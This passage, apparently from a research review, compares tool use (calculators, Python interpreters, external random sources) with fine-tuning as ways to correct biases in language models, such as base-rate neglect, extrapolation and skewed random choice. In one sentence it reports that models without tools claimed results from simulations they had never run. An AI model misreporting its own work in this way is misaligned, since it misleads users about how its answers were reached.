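A simple formula shows what these steps do to accuracy. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. Let r be the chance that the model calls the tool and a the chance that it accepts the result. Let e be the accuracy of the tool route, which depends mostly on encoding, and b the model's unaided accuracy. The tool determines the answer in a share r·a of cases, and in the rest the model relies on its own judgment:

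accuracy = r·a·e + (1 − r·a)·b

Subtracting b from the accuracy with the tool gives the tool's gain, r·a·(e − b), which is positive only if e exceeds b. With r = 0.9, a = 0.95, e = 0.95 and b = 0.4, accuracy with the tool is 0.855 × 0.95 + 0.145 × 0.4, or about 0.87.

If the developer makes the call compulsory, r becomes 1 and accuracy rises to about 0.92. If the model also accepts every result, accuracy reaches 0.95, the maximum that encoding errors allow. Training that raises unaided accuracy from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 1.5 points in the original example, but would add about 7 points if the model called the tool only 30% of the time. The value of correcting the weights depends on how many answers bypass the tool and on whether the same training also improves encoding.

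The condition e > b is harder to meet than it used to be. The six configurations that Jhang tested on textbook base-rate problems got almost everything right unaided, so a calculator could improve their results very little, and an occasional encoding error could make them worse. A calculator has more room to help with messy stories, but those are also harder to encode.

The formula assumes that the four quantities are independent of each other and of the problem's difficulty, and in practice they probably aren't. A model may call the tool most reliably on problems that look like calculations, where the tool helps least. Suppose half the problems are exercises, on which the model always calls the tool and would get 80% right without it. The other half are stories, on which it calls the tool 80% of the time and would get none right without it. The averages are still r = 0.9 and b = 0.4, but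 accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.83.

Acceptance matters more. A model that accepted correct results and rejected wrong ones would gain from a tool even if e were below b, but one that accepts only results matching its own answer gains nothing, however good the tool is, because it always gives its original answer. With a perfect tool, r = 0.9 and b = 0.4, such a model accepts 40% of results. Its accuracy is 0.40, although the formula gives 0.62.

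A tool can also improve accuracy without eliminating bias. Suppose every right answer is 9.2% and every wrong one is 91%. With an unaided accuracy of b = 0.4, the model overestimates the risk by 49 percentage points on average. With the tool and an accuracy of 0.87, the average overestimate falls to just under 11 points. That is a large improvement, but all the remaining errors are still overestimates.

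### What code adds in mathematics

In 2022 and 2023, researchers began prompting models to write their reasoning as a program and let an interpreter run it. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, credit the idea to 2023 publications by Chen and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues. Running the program avoids the arithmetic errors that spoil long chains of written reasoning. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues report gains of up to 13.5% on grade-school mathematics from this line of work. Later systems let the model alternate between writing, running code and reading the output, which researchers call tool-integrated reasoning.

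In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) give the most ambitious account of why this works. They argue that a tool lets a model reach solutions that it practically couldn't produce in text. Their proof uses a hypothetical function that returns an unpredictable string of m binary digits for each input. A model that can call the function gets the string at once, while a text-only model has to guess, and its chance of being right is 2⁻ᵐ, or less than one in a million when m is 20. The model with the tool can also write anything the text-only model can, by not calling the tool. So the set of solutions it produces with more than some small probability is strictly larger than the text-only model's.

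Lin and Xu also argue, more practically, that once a problem is large enough, a model can use some methods only by writing code. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, because a loop stays the same length however many times it runs. Describing each check in words would overflow any model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

Neither argument applies to the positive test, whose calculation fits on one line. Both arguments are about which solutions a model can reach, not how often it reaches the right one. The first half of the proof also relies on the model being free to ignore the tool, which a developer worried about bias would want to prevent.

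Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use a Python interpreter through reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with a text-only model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a larger collection. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

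| Problems | One attempt, Python | One attempt, text | 256 attempts, Python | 256 attempts, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH, hardest 512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The results for 256 attempts matter most for the theory. If code merely made the model more consistent, the text-only model should catch up with enough tries, but it didn't. Of the Omni-MATH problems, 15.4% were solvable only with Python and 1.8% only without it. However, the text-only baseline is labeled as plain Qwen3-8B, while the Python model had extra training, which may account for part of the gap.

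Code helped even on problems that don't reduce to a standard algorithm. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how readily routine computation could solve each Omni-MATH problem. The Python model's lead was largest on the most routine problems, but after 256 attempts it still led by about 9 points on the most abstract ones.

The model's written solutions suggest why. In a problem about polygons inside a circle, it reduced the geometry to an equation and used Python to test all 10,000 combinations of side counts. In a problem about complex numbers, it guessed an answer from a simple case and tried other cases numerically before looking for a proof. In a triangle problem, it set up coordinates and left the tedious arithmetic to Python.

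Applying Bayes' rule to three numbers is most like the triangle problem. The habit of trying cases could be more useful against base-rate neglect. Whoever writes a program to simulate 10,000 patients must decide how many are ill, which makes the prevalence hard to forget. Lin and Xu's problems didn't test this. Competition problems state everything the solver needs and usually don't tempt everyone toward the same wrong answer, so higher scores on them aren't evidence of reduced bias.

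### When models call the tool

By default, models often call the tool late or not at all. On AIME 2025, Lin and Xu's model wrote about 4,000 tokens on average before its first line of code. On one hard problem, 4 of its 16 attempts used no code. Lin and Xu then changed the training to favour correct solutions that used code early. After this change, the model made its first call after about 1,000 tokens, calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and all 16 attempts at the hard problem used code.

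Accuracy on AIME 2025 hardly changed even though r in the formula went up, as one would expect if the model did about as well without the tool on the additional calls. Using the tool more often helps only where the model's unaided answer is worse than its answer with the tool.

Many calls also come too late to affect the answer. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how much computation tool use takes in open models. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote an answer before calling Python in 81% of its runs on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Those runs used 1.77 times as much computation as the others. Instructions may explain some of these late calls, since a sample prompt from the study, for a different set of problems, includes an instruction to verify all calculations with Python before answering.

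Checking an answer is useful if the check is independent. But a model that has already reached an answer of 91% will probably write code that follows the same reasoning and returns the same answer. This would still appear as tool use in any log, so a developer who wants the calculator to correct a bias should look at both whether the model called it and whether it did so before settling on an answer.

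Su and colleagues also found unnecessary tool calls. When asked what organic farming excludes, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus found the answer by searching the web, then wrote a Python program to print the list it had compiled. It combined different kinds of tools in 59% of its runs on that set of questions. Those runs cost 2.42 times as much as its other runs, and the model was not clearly more accurate than its peers.

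The Qwen2.5 models tended to be less accurate on mathematics with Python than without it, which suggests that e was below b. Su and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little tool use in training. The largest of them got back an error or an empty result in a third of its runs on AIME 2024, often because its code didn't print the answer.

In one of these runs, the smallest Qwen2.5 model made two separate errors. It had to maximise an expression in complex numbers, and the correct answer was 540. It made a sign error in its algebra, then used Python to evaluate the resulting formula. It left out the print command, so it got no output and gave the formula as its answer. Printing the result wouldn't have corrected the answer, because Python would have accurately evaluated the wrong formula, giving about 601.

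A model that depends on a tool can also fail when the tool changes slightly. Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model trained for web research, had learned to call a tool named "search". Su and colleagues gave it the same kind of tool, named "google_search_tool", with a slightly different query format. On a set of factual questions, every run contained malformed calls, and the model answered 4.8% of the questions correctly. Requiring a tool call would not have fixed this, since the model was already attempting calls.

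How well a model reasons with code depends partly on its weights. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that the models that did this best more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backward from the goal. When they added examples of these behaviours to the training, two of three models improved. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.7% in the reinforcement-learning stage, while Qwen3-8B did worse than with the standard training.

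### When models accept the result

Models can also rely too much on a tool. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave language models the output of a deliberately broken calculator. The models often copied the false results, even for sums simple enough to do unaided. Warning them that the tool might be wrong helped. Those models are now old, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

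People also trust calculators that give wrong answers. In *When Calculators Lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an on-screen calculator to show false answers to college students, and many used them uncritically. People are less forgiving of forecasting formulas, possibly because a forecasting error becomes obvious once the outcome is known, whereas a calculator's wrong answer looks like any other number.

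A broken calculator is a rare problem in practice. The more common case is a working calculator with the wrong inputs, and there the model would have to doubt its own encoding. A rough estimate made before the call might help, but not if the estimate contains the same bias. (A program's output can also take the place of a justification, which is a cost even when the number is right.)

Models may also resist correct statistical answers about people. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a Bayesian reasoning task in more than 5,000 trials. The models performed about as well as people. They also judged the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had answered the same task, and condemned that person for the kind of statistical judgment the models themselves made. The experiments didn't involve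 tools, but a model that disapproves of a base-rate answer from a person might also override one from a calculator. Somebody should test that before relying on the calculator in hiring or policing.

### Tests on Bayesian updating

Older models had biases that code might correct. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates and committed the conjunction fallacy about as often as people do. The conjunction fallacy is the error of rating a combination of events as more likely than one of them alone.

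*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports the closest test of code on this kind of problem. The researchers invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave the model the starting probability of each class and the exact rules linking classes to experimental results. The model had to update the probabilities after each experiment, and the researchers compared its answer with the one Bayes' rule gives.

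In the easier version, where a formula gives the exact answer, five open models had to answer without reasoning. By the end, the probability they assigned to the true class was more than 30 points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. When three of the models reasoned first, most of the error disappeared, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and the remaining mistakes were numerical slips.

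The harder version required an integral with no exact solution. Without tools, Gemini-2.5-Pro did much worse on it than the ideal agent. Models without tools recognised that the problem needed a simulation, but either approximated too crudely or reported the output of a simulation they had never run. With a Python interpreter, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a working simulation, and its error and its shortfall relative to the ideal agent both fell almost to zero.

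This is good evidence that code fixes errors in carrying out a calculation, though only one model had the interpreter. It is much weaker evidence about base-rate neglect, because the prompt gave the starting probabilities explicitly and asked for an update, so the model hardly had to recognise the problem or decide which numbers mattered. Filbry and colleagues didn't try code on the easier version, which is closer to the positive test and which reasoning alone had nearly solved. A more useful experiment would give models long case histories that mention the prevalence only in passing, and compare their answers unaided, with code they write themselves, and with a calculator that requires them to enter the prevalence.

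Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities for related events were consistent. An event that includes another must be at least as likely, and the conjunction fallacy breaks this rule. They tested three models on this rule and two similar ones. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the cases. When they asked about all the events in one conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro broke one of the rules in three of 30 cases and Gemma-4-31B in one. This fits Jhang's finding that models rated combinations higher in separate queries.

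A calculator alone wouldn't help with this, because the errors are in the estimates the model would enter. A program that stored all the estimates could flag a combination rated more likely than one of its parts, but it couldn't identify which estimate was wrong. None of these experiments tested such a program.

They also did not test whether code improves calibration, which is how closely stated chances match actual frequencies. In principle, a program with records of a model's past forecasts could adjust new ones. If events forecast at 90% had happened 70% of the time, the program would change new 90% forecasts to 70%. It would need many past forecasts on similar questions, and it would lower every 90% forecast, including those for events that really were 90% likely.

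### Tests on random choice

The clearest evidence that code can reduce a bias comes from random choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a model was asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of cases. It chose 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 most often.

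These habits seem to come largely from the later stages of training. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that models assign to the digits 0 to 9 when asked to pick one at random without reasoning. The fully trained OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% on the digit 3, while its pretrained version put no more than 14% on any digit. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) also reports that tuned models deviate more from an even distribution than pretrained ones.

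The bias can do harm. Gu and colleagues told three recent Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, to keep an attacker from predicting the choice. The attacker learns the pattern and strikes the server that the model inspects least, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 minus the smallest inspection rate. Inspecting all four servers equally often would limit this to 75%. The models inspected some servers so rarely that the attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against the other two. The models interpreted the instruction correctly but couldn't choose evenly. In the number tests, neither reasoning nor changes to the sampling settings fixed the problem.

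Letting a model run Python can still produce skewed random numbers, even though Python has a standard function that picks numbers evenly. Gu and colleagues found that the Gemini models called the right function but still got badly skewed results. Such functions compute their numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Each call opened a fresh copy of the interpreter, which apparently started from a fixed seed. The model had recognised the problem and coded it correctly, but the software around the tool caused the error.

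Telling the models to take a new seed from the clock made their choices much more even. Gemini-3.0-Pro followed this instruction reliably, while Gemini-2.5 sometimes left out the line that set the seed. Choices made at nearly the same moment could still favour certain numbers, since their seeds were nearly the same. When Gu and colleagues had models make up their own seeds, the models favoured certain ones too.

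Supplying the randomness from outside worked better. The larger models correctly converted a random number between 0 and 1 into the required choice. To pick one of seven colours with 0.639, for example, the model multiplies by seven, gets 4.47, and takes the fifth colour. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* also recommends passing the result of an external generator to closed models, whose internal probabilities outsiders can't inspect. Gu and colleagues suggest a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so the model never has to handle seeds.

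## The case for correcting the weights

A calculator or an outside source of random numbers corrects only the answers the model uses it to produce. If a user says her fund has risen for three months and asks whether to put in more money, the model will probably answer without a tool, because the question doesn't look like a calculation. If the model is biased toward predicting that rises will continue, its advice will reflect that bias. A correction to the weights could affect this answer too, because the model uses its weights for every answer.

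Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, make the most direct case for correcting the weights. They trained a model not to extrapolate and argue that this kind of bias has to be corrected by training.

### Training a model to stop extrapolating

Their first test copies an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues ran on people in 2023. The forecaster sees a series of numbers from a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the one before it:

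next value = ρ × latest value + random shock

The persistence, ρ, is the share of the latest value that carries over to the next one on average. When ρ is 0, the series is noise around zero, so the best forecast is always 0. When ρ is 1, the series wanders with no tendency to return to zero, so the best forecast is the latest value. Gao and colleagues used persistences of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and shocks with a standard deviation of 20.

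In each round, the model saw the latest 40 values and forecast the next two, with no guidance on how to do it. It had therefore already forecast the next value one round earlier. The revision is the new forecast minus the old one, and the error is the actual value minus the new forecast. To measure overreaction, Gao and colleagues fitted this line:

error = a + b × revision

If a forecaster uses new information well, revisions don't predict errors and b is 0. A negative b means overreaction. With b = −0.456, for example, a forecast raised by 10 tends to overshoot the actual value by about 4.6 more than an unrevised one.

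The model was Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Before training, it overreacted at every level of persistence, most strongly at 0 and least at 1, as people did in the original experiment. Telling it to act as a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference. A prompt that described extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it helped more, moving b from −0.260 to −0.150 at persistence 1, but only from −0.456 to −0.438 at persistence 0.

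Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples from 128 new series at each of the six persistences. The target in each example was the conditional expectation, which is the persistence times the latest value, rather than the actual next value. This keeps random shocks out of the targets.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Each layer multiplies its input by grids of numbers. LoRA replaces such a grid, W, with W + BA, where B and A are narrow grids whose product has the same dimensions as W. If W had 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, for example, it would hold 25 million numbers, while B and A together could hold only 160,000. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as it did before. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W, and the model runs at its usual speed. The training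 cost a few hundred dollars.

The table shows the results on series the model hadn't seen. The last three columns give the standard deviation of the model's forecasts one step ahead, and the value it should have for a forecaster who knows the persistence. (The final column is a calculation from the process itself.)

| Persistence | b before | b after | Spread before | Spread after | Correct spread |
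|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.073 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.059 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.068 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.045 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.003 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.027 | 164.3 | 157.1 | No fixed value |

After training, none of the six coefficients differs significantly from zero. All are still slightly negative, though, and at persistence 0 the data are compatible with values from about −0.17 to just above 0, so some overreaction may remain.

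The spreads are better evidence than b that the training worked, because b doesn't measure the size of the errors. At persistence 0, a forecaster who first said 0 and then moved to 0.1 or −0.1 at random would get a b of −1, because every revision would be a mistake, even though the mistakes would be too small to matter much. Training improved the spreads a lot. Before training, the forecasts varied about as much as the series did, as they would if the model mostly repeated the latest value. Afterwards, they varied by roughly the right amount at every persistence where a right amount exists.

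The forecasts two steps ahead improved less. At persistence 0 they should all be 0, but their average rose from 3.0 before training to 6.0 after. They were still closer to 0 overall, because their spread fell from 21.2 to 12.1. The coefficient b doesn't measure the rise in the average, because the constant a in the fitted line accounts for any average error. The training removed most of the extrapolation from the forecasts one step ahead but left a different bias in the forecasts two steps ahead.

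### The stock-return test

Gao and colleagues also had the model forecast monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500. They gave it each company's returns over the past twelve months, without names or dates, so that it couldn't rely on memorized returns. Expected returns can't be observed, so they used the actual returns that followed as training targets. They trained the model on data from 2001 to 2011, used data from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on data from 2016 to 2024.

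The loading on the latest month measures how much the forecast changes with last month's return when the earlier returns stay the same. Before training it was 0.394, so if one share had returned 10 percentage points more than another last month, the model forecast that it would return about 3.9 points more next month. The rational-investor prompt raised the loading to 0.430, and the warning lowered it to 0.234. Fine-tuning brought it to −0.120, so the model forecast a small reversal.

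Actual returns reversed slightly in the test period, but their loading was only −0.048. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0, but the trained model's loading still falls outside it. Training seems to have replaced a large error in one direction with a smaller one in the other.

The trained model's average forecast was also much too high, at 2.9% a month, when shares returned 1.1%. Compounded over a year, that is 41% instead of 14%. Before training, the average forecast was correct, at 1.1%. The cause may be how the model learns from realised returns. Fine-tuning teaches it which text is likely to come next, and it then writes the most likely forecast, which may differ from the average of the possible returns.

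The trained forecasts were still better in one respect. Before training, shares with higher forecasts tended to have lower returns. Afterwards they tended to have higher returns, although a 1-point difference in forecasts corresponded to only about a 0.14-point difference in returns. The trained model might therefore help an investor a little in choosing between shares, but its forecasts would badly mislead anyone deciding how much to invest in shares overall.

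### Does a bias in the weights have to be corrected there?

The argument for training starts from the claim that the bias lies in the model's parameters. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model absorbed it in pretraining from financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums, where people often extrapolate, and that human feedback may have reinforced it. Because a prompt doesn't change the parameters, they conclude that prompts can't remove the bias and that the correction has to be made in the parameters.

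The claim about the parameters is trivially true in one sense, since everything a model does depends on its parameters and its input. The claim that the bias came from financial writing is more substantial, but the experiments don't test it. The first task used abstract numbers and didn't mention finance, and training can override a habit whatever its origin, so successful training doesn't show where the habit came from. The explanation is plausible and consistent with Itzhak and colleagues' evidence that models inherit many biases from pretraining.

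Even if the claim is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an error can be corrected somewhere other than where it arises, as glasses correct short-sightedness without changing the eye. Models' skewed "random" choices come largely from training, but an outside source of random numbers can correct them. In Gao and colleagues' own results, the warning reduced b at persistence 1 by about 40%, and the loading on the latest month by about the same proportion, without changing any parameters.

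If a model must forecast well without help from its input or from tools, someone has to change its weights. Whether that matters depends on how often the model will work without such help.

The question format may also have contributed to the bias. Gao and colleagues asked the model to predict the change from the latest value, rather than the next value, to imitate the way people start from the last point on a graph. A small predicted change then produces a forecast close to the latest value, which is the error they were measuring. Bini and colleagues asked for the next values directly, and their larger models forecast almost rationally one step ahead. Those were different models, so the comparison proves little, but asking Qwen3-32B for the next value would have been an easy way to test a change in its environment.

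### The comparison with code

Gao and colleagues compared fine-tuning only with the two prompts, which tell the model what attitude to take or what to avoid but don't give it a method. More importantly, they didn't compare it with a model that can run code, even though the task is an ordinary statistical calculation.

Take a series with an average of zero, a persistence of 0.2 and a latest value of 10. The rational forecast is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and two steps ahead it is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A forecaster who mostly repeats the latest value will say something near 10. A program doesn't know the persistence either, but it can estimate it from the 40 values in a few lines:

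estimated ρ = sum of (each value × the previous value) / sum of (each previous value squared)

With 40 values, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, so about two times in three it will fall between 0.04 and 0.36, giving a forecast between 0.4 and 3.6. The forecast is imprecise, but any value in that range is much nearer to 2 than to 10, and the error is small compared with the random shocks, whose standard deviation is 20.

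By the same reasoning, the program's forecasts in the experiment would have had a spread of roughly 3.2 at persistence 0, where every forecast should be 0. The trained model's forecasts had a spread of 4.0. So a few lines of code should do about as well as fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, at least at this persistence. The formula tends to underestimate persistences close to 1, and the trained model may do better there because its training included the same six persistences.

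A model that writes its own code might choose a worse method, such as extending a straight line through the last five values. A forecasting program that a developer has written and checked would avoid this, but only for the kinds of series the developer had in mind. For the share returns, the obvious alternative is an ordinary regression on the data from 2001 to 2011. Nobody has published a comparison of these options with the fine-tuned model, so the claim that extrapolation must be corrected in the weights has not been tested against the strongest alternative.

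This task is also hard to use as an argument for training, because the training targets came from a formula. Anyone who can produce 30,000 correct forecasts with that formula can also use it to make the forecast, without training a model. Training becomes more valuable if the model learns something from such examples that it can use where no formula is available.

### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian program

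Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested that. In their main task, a model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then learns which flight the traveller prefers. The traveller's tastes stay the same throughout, and the model has to infer them from the choices. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

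There were 624 possible travellers, each with a different combination of tastes. That is few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program starts by treating all 624 as equally likely, then updates each one's probability after every choice, based on whether that traveller would have made it. If the traveller picks a fast flight for $750 over a slow one for $100, travellers who put a low price above everything become implausible. The program recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It can't reach 100%, because five choices don't always reveal what someone wants.

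Untrained models barely learned from the choices. Three small open models were still at 37 or 38% accuracy after five rounds, while random guessing would give 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the stronger models at the time, reached 51%, and people playing the assistant reached 47%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models often fall back on assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. This is nearly the opposite of base-rate neglect, since the model gives too much weight to its starting assumption and too little to the new evidence.

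Changing the environment helped very little when Qiu and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 9B, one of the open models. Asking the model to reason step by step, giving it numbers instead of descriptions, and extending the task to 30 rounds all left its accuracy at 36 to 39%. When they told it what the Bayesian program had worked out about the traveller's tastes, it still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. Even when it had a correct description of someone's tastes, the model couldn't use it to choose the right flight.

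Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three open models on 6,240 conversations, in two versions. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller really preferred. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it recommended whatever the Bayesian program would have, even when the program was wrong. Training took about an hour per model on four specialised chips. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

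| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A teacher who makes mistakes gets better results here than one who is always right. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals what the traveller wants, so the correct answer depends on something nobody could have known. The program's answer is the best guess from the evidence so far, which is what the model needs to learn to make. Qiu and colleagues checked whether mistakes in general were helping, perhaps by stopping the model from memorising. When they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%, so the program's mistakes helped because they were reasonable guesses.

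The trained models also did better on tasks they had not trained on. On hotels, described by distance, price, rating and amenities, the models trained on the program's answers scored between 59% and 66%, compared with 36 to 41% for the untrained models. The more demanding test was shopping for real products with written descriptions, where a user might want an eco-friendly bed with drawers:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on flights | Trained on shopping |
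|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 73% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 70% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 69% | 81% |

The transfer from flights to shopping is the best evidence for correcting the weights. It is hard to write an exact Bayesian program for shopping because the range of things a shopper might want is too large and ill-defined to list easily. A program that handles only flights could still teach a model something useful about shopping. The transfer was incomplete, since training on shopping itself gave another 11 or 12 points. All the tasks also had the same structure of repeated choices followed by feedback, so it doesn't follow that a model trained on flights would handle the positive test any better.

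On the flight task itself, the Bayesian program still did better than any of the trained models. Qiu and colleagues also combined the two approaches by asking the models what they believed about the traveller's tastes and letting an external rule choose the flight. This raised untrained Gemma from 37% to 48% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 51% to 57%, far smaller gains than those from training. But the models still had to infer the tastes, since the external rule handled only the last step. A system in which the model only copied each flight's details into the Bayesian program should come close to 81%, because the flights are already described by four labelled features. Where someone can write the program, using it directly is probably still better.

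With real people, however, the trained models predicted choices better than the Bayesian program did. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 participants to state their tastes and then choose flights, and the choices often contradicted the stated tastes. Trained Gemma also beat the program in simulations where travellers made between 10% and 60% of their choices at random. The program assumed that travellers never make mistakes, so it treated every careless choice as evidence about their tastes. Qiu and colleagues didn't compare the models with a better program that allows for some carelessness. Still, the result shows that an exact calculation with wrong assumptions can do worse than an approximate one.

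Training also helped less with real people, because the untrained models were already doing fairly well. Most people prefer cheap, short flights, so always assuming this is often right. The trained models improved as they learned more about each person, but only some ended up doing better than the untrained versions.

### Whether the trained model has beliefs that it uses

A model could imitate the Bayesian program without doing anything like Bayesian reasoning. It might have learned shortcuts that happen to work for flights, and then there would be less reason to trust it on other tasks. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly Gemma, to find out whether this had happened.

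In the first comparison, the model trained on the program's answers recommended the same flight as the program in 84% of cases, against 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it recommended a different flight, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last.

They then looked for beliefs about the traveller's tastes in the model's activations, using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from the activations. If a probe can predict the Bayesian program's estimate of the traveller's attitude to price, the activations contain that information. The probes could predict these estimates in both trained models from about the middle layers onward, more accurately in the model trained on the program's answers. The probes found almost nothing in the untrained model, so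 the training had apparently put the beliefs there.

A model can contain information without using it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the models' beliefs. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the evidence pointed strongly to one taste, such as a liking for low prices. They then blended this average into the activations from a new conversation and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, the program's would have. The model trained on the program's answers responded correctly 77% of the time, with equal weight given to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The model trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance, so it seemed to make little use of its beliefs.

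In a last test, the researchers read the beliefs out of each model and put them into the exact formula for choosing a flight. If a model was using its beliefs badly, the formula should choose better than the model. Using the formula raised agreement with the program only from 84 to 86% for the model trained on the program's answers, but from 69 to 78% for the other model. The first model was therefore already making nearly the best use of its beliefs, and its remaining errors came mostly from slightly wrong beliefs.

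Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the trained model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Their intervention worked only when they changed many positions and layers at once, and they couldn't identify how the model combines its beliefs into a choice. They studied only one task and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even so, the results are evidence against the suspicion that training only teaches a model which answers to give. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't test whether the same beliefs also appear when the model shops for beds. Finding those beliefs there would strengthen the support for the hope of transfer.

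### What training offers and what it risks

Training has practical advantages where it works. The model doesn't have to recognise that a question calls for a tool, so the failures of recognition and acceptance that limit a calculator don't arise. A LoRA correction doesn't make the model more expensive to run. Training could also correct informal judgments that nobody would think of sending to a program, such as the advice about the rising fund, but there is little evidence for this so far. Gao and colleagues tested the model only on the kinds of prompts they had used in training, and never asked it for advice in ordinary language. The shopping results come closest to showing that a correction can spread to informal material.

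Every correction to the weights needs a standard to train toward. For the autoregressive series, the standard was exact. For share returns, it was the actual returns between 2001 and 2011, and the trained model learned to expect more reversal than later occurred in the market. For many of the judgments where external tools are least useful, such as whether to trust a job applicant's references, nobody has a correct answer for each case. A developer can then train only on examples that resemble the real task and hope that the correction generalizes.

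Training that corrects a bias in one setting can also do harm in another. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) gave models a demand-forecasting task in which the forecast should ignore the latest sales figure when the market is stable and move 94% of the way toward it when the market is unstable. The models, like people, reacted too much in stable markets and too little in unstable ones. Training a model simply to react less would help with the first error but worsen the second. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by including series with a persistence of 1, where the full reaction is correct. But the flight task also needed models to react more to new evidence, and nobody has checked how a model trained against extrapolation would do on that task.

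Bini and colleagues found human-like biases in the longer-term forecasts of large models that forecast rationally in the short term. A developer who tests a correction only one step ahead could therefore miss much of the problem, as the two-step results from Qwen3-32B suggest.

Training can also change abilities that the developer didn't mean to change. Gao and colleagues chose LoRA partly to prevent this, and they write that it preserves the model's general understanding of language, but they tested the model only on forecasting. Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that other abilities stay the same, because the model runs on the sum of the old weights and the addition. An addition of less than 1% was enough to transform the model's forecasts, so it could in principle alter other answers too. Itzhak and colleagues saw one such side effect, a belief bias that appeared only after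 fine-tuning.

Running this kind of training independently also requires access to the weights, so a hospital or bank that uses a closed commercial model depends on what the developer offers. The correction applies to only one model, and the model's owner has to repeat and retest it when a new version arrives.

Training may still be the better remedy for errors that are hard to hand to a tool. For logic, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that prompts can help but suggests that fully consistent reasoning would require a change in training.

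## Belief bias in syllogisms as a direct comparison of the two approaches

Researchers have come closest to trying both kinds of correction on one problem in their work on logic. In early 2026, research teams competed to build systems that judge simple arguments by their logic alone. Some teams trained a model to do this. Others had a model translate each argument for a solver or a lookup table, which then determined whether the argument was valid.

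The arguments were syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion would have to be true whenever both premises were. This one is valid, although nobody believes its conclusion:
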